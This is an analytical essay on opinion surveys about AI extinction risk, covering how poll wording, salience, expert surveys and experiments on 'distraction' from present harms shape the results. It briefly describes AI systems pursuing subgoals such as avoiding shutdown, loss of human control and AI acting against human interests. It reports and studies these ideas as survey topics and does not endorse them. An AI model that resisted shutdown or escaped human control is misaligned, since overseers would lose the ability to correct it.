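| YouGov, 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | US adults | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
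| YouGov, 18 February–1 March 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood of human extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
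| CBS News, published 18 September 2026 | US adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Labow (AP-NORC), 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

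The same belief can count as worry in some polls and not in others. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually kill everyone would probably agree with CAIS that reducing the risk should be a global priority, and tell Quinnipiac that they were concerned. But they would probably tell The Argument that extinction was not likely. Their answer to Politico could go either way, because 5% is a small number but an enormous risk when everyone's life is at stake.

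"Concerned" is the hardest of these words to interpret, because it mixes how probable people think an outcome is, how bad it would be, and how much they dwell on it. A person could be very concerned about a 1% chance of extinction this decade and hardly concerned about a 50% chance a thousand years from now. "Likely" should measure belief more cleanly, but the two polls that used it got results 26 points apart. The later poll has the lower figure, so rising alarm can't explain the gap. One poll sampled adults and the other registered voters, but that difference seems too small to explain the whole gap.

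Part of the explanation may be that people readily call dramatic statements about AI likely. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity and 60% thought it likely that AI would help solve problems such as cancer and climate change, so at least 13% must have thought both likely. AI could do both in turn, but the overlap should make us cautious about treating the 53% as a settled forecast. In the same poll, 63% thought it likely that humans would lose control of AI, ten points more than thought it likely to destroy humanity, so some respondents do distinguish loss of control from extinction.

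In early 2026, 41% of respondents were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, compared with 43% who were concerned about AI doing so in 2023. The 2026 figure should have been higher, since AI is a technology and respondents could also have had nuclear weapons or engineered viruses in mind. It was probably lower because a named danger is easier to picture than an unnamed one, though concern may have fallen between the two polls.

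Answers to policy questions depend just as much on the options offered. Public First gave Politico's respondents two positions, and 48% thought AI was good enough and development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose a slowdown, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the Politico poll, many people who would have liked a slowdown had to choose between pausing and continuing. The CBS headline, that Americans want to slow AI development "but not stop it", fits Quinnipiac's result better than Politico's.

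The Politico poll also measured belief in the risk and support for a pause among the same people. Among Trump voters, 60% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and 44% wanted a pause. Among Harris voters, the figures were 70% and 58%. Support for a pause was lower than belief in the risk in both groups, even though people could also want a pause for reasons unrelated to extinction. Sputnik reported that 43% would accept falling behind other countries in exchange for safer systems, while 37% would accept the risk to keep America's lead.

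About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. But in Quinnipiac's poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The two results are compatible, because a person can believe that an executive is honestly frightened and still not trust the executive to run the company safely.

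### Agreement and salience

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. A poll can find majority agreement on an issue with low salience, even one that hardly anyone was thinking about before the interview. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of adults agreed with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement on extinction risk, but that 68% worried about AI's harms "only a little bit" or not at all in daily life.

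Jain's poll shows the gap most clearly because it put both questions to the same voters. Although 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but ranked at least two other issues above AI, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and put AI in their top two.

The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" is too harsh. Jain let them pick only two items from the list, and someone struggling with rent and medical bills may have used both picks before getting to AI. They may also have thought the danger was distant or that they could do nothing about it. Theusch, the truck driver, told the AP that he had no way to control where AI was going. In YouGov's spring poll, 61% of people expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own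 lives a lot. Since extinction would affect their own lives, many people seem to keep the idea somewhat separate from their everyday expectations.

The poll that FLI released with its 2025 statement found large majorities for caution, but it did not show that those people would vote on the issue, which matters for anyone who cites polls as a mandate. A politician who ignores a view that 60% hold weakly may lose fewer votes than one who offends the 6% who care a great deal. But Jain's interviews took place before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's thread, so AI may rank higher now.

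### Did the warnings change people's minds?

Differences between polls taken before and after a warning are weak evidence of the warning's effect, because long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI is rare, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out. Comparing YouGov's 43% in 2023 with Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026, for example, would mostly show the difference between the two polls' questions.

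Where pollsters repeated a question, the September warnings look less decisive, because attitudes were getting worse well before then. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become more negative after two years of improvement, with the sharpest change among young adults. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) used interviews from June. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

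Quinnipiac repeated that last question in its September poll and got 53%. The public's overall view of AI had therefore not visibly changed after a summer of AI break-ins, an open letter from more than a thousand AI employees and a thread with over 150 million views. Fear of extinction could still have risen, since people can come to believe that AI might kill everyone without changing their minds about whether it is useful at work.

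The 2023 evidence is similar. Between Rethink Priorities' surveys in April and June, Hinton left Google and CAIS published its statement. The share of people who worried little or not at all fell only from 71% to 68%. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50% would mean no difference. But the June survey came only three days after the CAIS statement, so we can infer little about the statement's longer-term effect.

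Even a large rise in public concern would be hard to attribute to the researchers' warnings, because the break-ins, the employees' letter and Coxon's thread all came between July and September 2026, while more capable models kept coming out. The warnings were also partly responses to the break-ins. If a break-in frightens both the public and researchers, and the researchers then speak out, public concern will rise after they speak even if their warnings have no effect.

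Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help pollsters measure changes in opinion. For a survey on AI, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) questioned 1,241 people in February or March 2026 and again in June or July, retaining 93% of the first group. A pollster with such a panel knows that any change in the results comes from people changing their answers, rather than from a different mix of respondents. The pollster could also ask who had seen a particular warning.

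Suppose concern rises from 40% to 55% among people who saw the warning and from 35% to 45% among people who didn't. Concern rose by 15 points in the first group and 10 in the second, so the best estimate of the warning's effect is the 5-point difference. Even that could be too high, because people who notice a researcher's resignation probably also read more about AI break-ins.

A pollster who interviews people every day could instead compare people questioned just before an unexpected warning with people questioned just after. The two groups should be alike, since nobody chose an interview date with the warning in mind. But this works badly when other news breaks at the same time. On the day Coxon resigned, for example, OpenAI also told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model.

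The cleanest method is an experiment in which researchers give a randomly chosen half of a sample a warning to read, give the other half an unrelated text, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are chosen at random, incidents and news coverage should affect both equally. But reading a paragraph in a survey is not much like seeing a warning repeated for weeks by friends, reporters and politicians. Many people in the comparison group may also have seen the real warning already, which would make its effect look smaller. Questioning both groups again a month later would at least show whether the effect had lasted.

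## How AI researchers' answers differ from the public's

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that the median American adult put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15%. That October, in the largest survey of AI researchers at that point, the median answer was 5%, even though the researchers' question had no end date and covered some outcomes short of extinction. Researchers who sign warnings about extinction belong to a field that appears less worried than the public in most surveys.

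### Why signatures can't replace a survey

The signatories of a public statement are not a random sample of AI researchers, because organisers choose whom to approach and rarely reveal who refused. A good survey starts from a list compiled without regard to people's views, and its organisers report how many replied. The survey can also record doubts and answers between the extremes.

A poll loses this advantage if the organisers choose respondents partly for their opinions. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 people who attended an event in February 2026 gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, recommended memos to them by central figures in the same circle, and then polled them. The 25% figure describes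 only the views of those 59 people, so it would be misleading to quote it as the view of AI researchers.

### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey and has asked much the same questions since 2016. In 2023 it randomly gave each participant one of three questions about extinction. It also asked everyone how good or bad "high-level machine intelligence" would be in the long run. The term means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

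| What researchers gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes that outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause that outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

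Wording evidently affects experts too. The question about losing control produced the higher figure, though it should have produced the lower one, since losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Perhaps a specific route makes the outcome easier to imagine. But the doubled median exaggerates the difference. People like round numbers, and hardly anyone answered between 5% and 10%, so a small shift in answers moved the median from one to the other. The share who gave at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%.

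The question about high-level machine intelligence asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist, and it covered any extremely bad outcome, so its answers should have been higher than those to the general question about extinction. But they averaged 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general question. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which probably lowered their answers by reminding them of the other possibilities.

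Forecasts of dates varied even more with how the question was asked. When AI Impacts gave respondents a probability and asked for a date, their answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, compared with 34 years when it gave them dates and asked for probabilities.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses a more extreme case from another study, in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. That seems right, though it doesn't show which format better reflects people's real beliefs.

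The 5% is also not strictly an estimate of extinction risk, because the questions also covered severe disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't separate the two, and that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study that asked only about extinction, by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events.

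Critics also questioned who had answered the survey and how carefully. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a researcher who had ignored the invitation suspected that the survey attracted junior people and those keen to be heard. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most participants were "performing a careful risk analysis".

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, so the first worry is reasonable, but there is good evidence against it. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and seniority made little difference to the answers. Participants who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so committed worriers can't have produced the result. But this strengthens Dietterich's objection, because if people who had barely considered the subject gave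 the same answer as everyone else, the 5% can hardly come from careful analysis. The median is better evidence that worry extends well beyond the signatories than that the chance is about 5%.

Despite their risk estimates, only a minority of the researchers favoured slower progress. Seventy per cent wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more. But when AI Impacts asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose a slower pace and nearly 40% a faster one. More than half also thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

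### What the newer surveys add

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

This is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, since a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The 3.4% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and disempowerment (1%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. But adding up the four categories for harmful or careless use in the same way gives nearly 25%,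 so the total for existential risk would still be much lower.

The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe treats them as having special insight into the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. AI Impacts objects that O'Donovan and colleagues' survey had a response rate of only 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They emailed 99,516 authors and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3%.

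The survey came out in March 2026, but the researchers answered it in June and July 2024. AI Impacts also ran a new round in 2024 and still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

LEAP is a more recent project in which the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of experts. Its report appeared to give a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the panellists had instead predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most closely matched the "rapid" scenario. They could all expect 23% of the panel to say so without any of them thinking that rapid progress had a 23% chance. The institute changed the wording in November 2025.

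The large surveys of AI researchers all predate the Hugging Face break-in, the employees' letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation. Paul Christiano became noticeably more worried between September and November 2026, but we don't know whether the typical researcher did too.

### Does knowing more make researchers worry more?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the source of the disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academics.

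Many respondents did not know basic AI safety terms. Only 21% knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown.

People who knew the concept better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field found a bigger contrast for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than people. Of those who knew the term at least fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the others.

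Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But the cause could run the other way, because researchers who already worry about catastrophe have a reason to study AI safety that those who find the idea silly lack.

The safety researchers make this reading more plausible. They were about 9% of respondents, and most came from a Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field did the study. They know the terms because of their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were worried. Their average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Although the group is small, its answers differ enough that it could produce much of a −0.23 correlation by itself.

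Field also gave each participant one of four texts at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell on AI alignment, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None had a clear effect on people's beliefs, but the texts took less than five minutes to read and only 87 participants continued past them, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. The result is therefore only weak evidence against ignorance being the main reason for low concern, even though a good explanation should have changed some people's beliefs if it were.

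The AI Impacts results also count somewhat against Field's explanation. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave only slightly higher probabilities than those who hadn't.

Few of Field's respondents dismissed the subject altogether. While 43% thought that people overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% held both views.

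### The same questions for experts and the public

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. They recruited the public by randomly sampling home addresses, and the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. The experts' answers represent only those who replied, because nobody has reliable figures on the profession as a whole.

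The comparison below also uses two other chapters of the study, McClain and colleagues' *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*. "Highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI is likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
| AI is unlikely to cause major harm to humans | 18% | 46% |
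| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |
| AI will harm US elections | 50% | 61% |
| Little or no confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

Experts are much less worried than the public about jobs and about major harm from AI. The question about major harm is the closest of these to extinction, but the two are only loosely related, since "major harm to humans" could also mean a wave of deaths from faulty medical software. Experts are at least as worried as the public about misinformation, bias and elections. They have little more confidence in the companies than the public does, although this depends on where they work. Sixty per cent of experts at universities lack confidence in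 companies, compared with 39% of those in private business.

Men are more positive about AI than women are, and most AI researchers are men, but that doesn't explain the overall gap between experts and the public. Among men, 63% of experts and 22% of the public expected AI to be good for the United States. Among women, the figures were 36% and 12%.

The two groups also chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues had given researchers a list of harms from a 2023 survey of the British public. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social interaction. The groups differed far more on benefits. Over a third of the British public did not think AI could improve people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers.

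Experts can be optimistic about AI and still see danger in it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a study by Bao and colleagues in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

An earlier study suggests that the groups also weigh risk and benefit differently. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts to each rate 15 of 71 short scenarios, which ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI considering humans a threat. On the whole, experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether a scenario was good or bad overall.

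An expert and a layperson could agree on the size of a risk and still disagree about whether to accept it. Knowing how a neural network works helps someone estimate the risk, but it doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk other people should bear. Who enters the field may also partly explain the experts' calm, since people who expect AI to be a disaster have a good reason to choose another career.

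### An evening at Harvard

Surveys like these record opinions at one moment. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 11 March 2026, to measure any change in their views. Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

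About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose from seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Kestin and Soares adapted the question from AI Impacts but told people to assume that companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised their estimates.

The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. That overstates how persuasive the evening was, because the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. Of the rest, 29 chose a higher range and six chose a lower one. People also became somewhat more confident in their estimates.

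Agreement with the CAIS sentence started at 93%, which left little room for an increase. It rose to 96%, a net gain of about two people. The share who *strongly* agreed rose more, from 73% to 85%.

How far people moved depended on how much they already knew:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
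| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. The result for the 15 near-newcomers is hard to explain by chance. Nine of them changed their answers, and all nine went up. If each was equally likely to go either way, that would happen only once in 512 times. The drop among self-described experts is much weaker evidence, because it comes from only two people, who would both go down a quarter of the time by chance.

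Before the event, people who knew the arguments well were not noticeably more or less worried than newcomers. This differs from Field's result, but everyone in the audience had chosen to attend an event on a book about AI causing human extinction. In another survey, in 2024, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the CAIS statement. Sceptics who had read enough to dismiss the subject probably stayed away, so we can learn little from this audience about how familiarity relates to worry elsewhere.

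Kestin and Soares had no control group, such as a similar audience at a talk by a critic of the book. We therefore can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from wanting to agree with a speaker who was still in the room. The survey was anonymous, which should have reduced that pressure. Kestin and Soares also didn't survey the audience again later to see whether the change had lasted.

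Soares is also president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. He was the speaker, and he co-wrote both the book and the study that measured how well he had persuaded people. Kestin and Soares publish enough detail for readers to check most of their arithmetic, and they admit that the audience was self-selected and the expert group too small. But somebody with no stake in the result should repeat the study, preferably with an audience that didn't choose the topic.

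## Experiments on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

An hour of argument about extinction raised the Harvard audience's estimates of the risk. Supporters of the distraction hypothesis worry that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography. Two political scientists in Zurich tested part of the hypothesis on 10,800 people in 2024.

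### Three versions of the claim

In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, February 2024), Alex Hanna, director of research at DAIR, and the linguist Emily Bender argued that extinction warnings distract from present harms. They listed discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft through management software, and the traumatic work of labelling toxic material for chatbots. They argued that companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They also criticised the voluntary commitments AI executives made to President Biden in 2023 as toothless and too concerned with theoretical dangers. They told the public not to be fooled either, but their main complaint was about regulators.

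In June 2023, the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* complained that doomsday talk was dominating debates about AI. It argued that countries compete to build AI if they think it is all-powerful, which helps technology firms, and that such talk lets a uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation and leaves others out. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told *Nature* that the industry's letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

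A third complaint is that extinction warnings distort the public's sense of proportion. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that catastrophe "sells too well", and that misinformation, privacy hazards and algorithmic bias seem trivial to the public beside human annihilation.

The hypothesis that extinction warnings distract from present harms could be about public concern, press attention, or money and policy effort, and it could be true of one without being true of the others. A voter who reads about extinction might worry as much as before about biased hiring software, while a newspaper drops its investigation of that software and a legislature devotes its only AI hearing to superintelligence.

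Blake Richards and three colleagues suggested in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that extinction warnings could distract from present harms because people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) adds that talent and funding might also run short. But finite attention doesn't necessarily mean that present harms will get less of it. Attention to extinction risk could replace attention to subjects unrelated to AI, and someone who learns of one danger from a technology may become more wary of its other dangers.

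### Price's reply to Nature

Huw Price wrote his first reply to the editorial, *Nature and the Machines* (2023), with the historian Matthew Connelly. They had a version ready by 22 July, less than a month after the editorial appeared. In his later paper, Price argued for working on both kinds of risk, noting that the same regulators will have to deal with both. He also quoted Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's point that decisions about a technology now can heavily constrain later ones.

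Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas for his point that the burden of proof is unequal. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because sending a real case home could be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go free because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price thinks extinction risk should be handled the way an emergency room handles possible heart attacks.

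None of this addresses *Nature*'s causal claim that doomsday talk was weakening the case for regulation. The claim could be true even if the risk of extinction were large. Price calls the recent polarisation "a wholly unnecessary distraction", but he offers no data on whether either side has drawn attention away from the other.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the version about public concern. They ran three online experiments, each with different participants, through Prolific, which Rethink Priorities had also used. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Study 1 began on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 on 13 June with 4,800 Americans.

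Each study had four groups. One read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short opening text. A second read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi took real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of The New York Times, to keep the writing style similar across groups.

Participants then rated existential harms, immediate harms and benefits. In Study 1 they rated AI's *capability*, meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be. In Study 2 they therefore asked separately about *likelihood* (whether it would happen within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did). In Study 3 they asked about all three.

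The researchers also preregistered the studies, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. With so many possible comparisons, researchers could otherwise pick whichever came out best and present it as the one they had meant to test.

The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. A raw p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted p-value corrects for the number of tests.

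| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Raw p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| Capability for existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Capability for existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability for immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
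| Capability for immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability for immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest not changing. The effect was modest, but it came from only five headlines.

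If the headlines had distracted people, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Six of the seven rose, though only the rise in Study 1 is clearly more than chance. The other fell by 0.42.

### The drop in Study 2

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. Testing that many and counting every raw p-value below 0.05 as a finding would produce three or four findings on average, even if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this with a method that raises p-values by less than the simplest correction, which multiplies each one by the number of tests. After correction, the drop in perceived impact had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold.

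That is not a good reason to dismiss the drop. The difference between 0.049 and 0.051 is negligible, and before correction a drop this large would have come up by chance less than once in 200 times. Correction is also meant to stop researchers from reporting effects that don't exist. Here the researchers conclude that there is no effect, and a stricter correction makes that conclusion easier to reach.

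Study 3 gives a better reason to doubt that the warnings distract people. It was larger, and each participant rated every statement about immediate harm, whereas each participant in Study 2 rated only one, chosen at random. The ratings in Study 3 should therefore be less noisy, and perceived impact did not fall. Estimates calculated from the published p-values are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point ratings of immediate harm. A tiny distraction effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least among Americans who have just read the headlines.

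But half of Study 2's participants were British and none of Study 3's were, so Study 3 could not have detected an effect of the headlines that was limited to Britons. The two estimates differ by 0.53 points, more than chance would usually produce, so a real difference between the studies may be part of the reason.

The drop may also reflect a change in how people used the scale rather than a loss of concern. Someone who has just read five headlines about extinction may rate the impact of job losses 7 instead of 8 because they now reserve the top of the scale for something worse. The BMJ author described something similar. In Study 2, the same headlines also seemed to make immediate harms look *more* likely, though chance could more easily explain that result.

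The impact scale is hard to interpret. In Study 3, participants rated the impact of existential harms about the same as that of immediate ones, but they are unlikely to have thought biased software would be as bad as a catastrophe for humanity. More likely, the word "significant" was too vague, or many participants rated every harm near the top of the scale.

That also complicates the study's other main finding, that people worry more about present harms than existential ones. Participants rated present harms higher on likelihood and capability, but not on impact, and a person can think extinction unlikely and still fear it more than losing a job. The ratings therefore don't support the claim in a photo caption in the University of Zurich's release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that "we fear for our jobs more than we fear for our survival". Emma Hoes's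 statement in the same release was more careful than the paper's title. She said only that talk of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

### What five headlines can't show

Ratings can miss distraction because a participant can give 9 out of 10 to both extinction and misinformation, while someone with one free evening or one vote has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in the first two studies to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but they used the ratings to test the distraction hypothesis in the published article.

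Participants also answered right after a single reading, so these experiments couldn't detect whether people who hear about extinction every day for two weeks lose patience with other AI stories.

Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments compared different kinds of story but not different speakers, so their results don't show whether a warning signed by Geoffrey Hinton would displace more or less concern about present harms than an ordinary news item would.

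The biggest gap in the evidence is that the participants were members of the public, while Hanna and Bender's complaint was mainly about regulators. Editors have a fixed number of pages and legislators have a fixed number of staff, so they face a trade-off that survey participants don't. Headlines about extinction might change what a committee discusses that month without reducing the public's concern for present harms.

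No other team appears to have repeated the experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, still called the question contested. It cited Hoes and Gilardi as evidence that the warnings do not distract individuals, but left open how they affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For the other side, it cited Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

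### What newspapers cover

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 English-language news articles that reported negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could count towards several categories. Extinction did not take up a large part of the coverage, which suggests that it had not crowded other harms out of the news.

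| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (including jobs, deception and elections) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (including privacy and bias) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (including over-reliance and mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (including child abuse material) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Even the 7.2% covers more than extinction, because it also includes loss of control and AI systems that act against human interests. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk more than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

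The categories are approximate because Allaham and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the articles. When they checked a sample of 1,060 harms by hand, they found about 15% in a plainly wrong category. They could also retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls, so some major newspapers may be underrepresented. Still, if most coverage had been about extinction, sorting errors would have to be very large to hide it.

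*Nature* could still have been right about June 2023. An average over nearly three years would hide a few weeks of intense coverage after the CAIS statement, and these figures count a front-page story the same as a paragraph on page 20. They also don't show how much more attention the press would have given to bias and privacy if nobody had mentioned extinction. But given these figures, it is hard to argue that extinction dominated the news about AI's harms for long.

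### Money, research and rules

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the policy version of the distraction argument as a claim that talk of extinction has four effects: hype and investment increase, executives who want to regulate themselves gain influence, companies steer debate towards the future, and politicians legislate for future systems. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address present harms.

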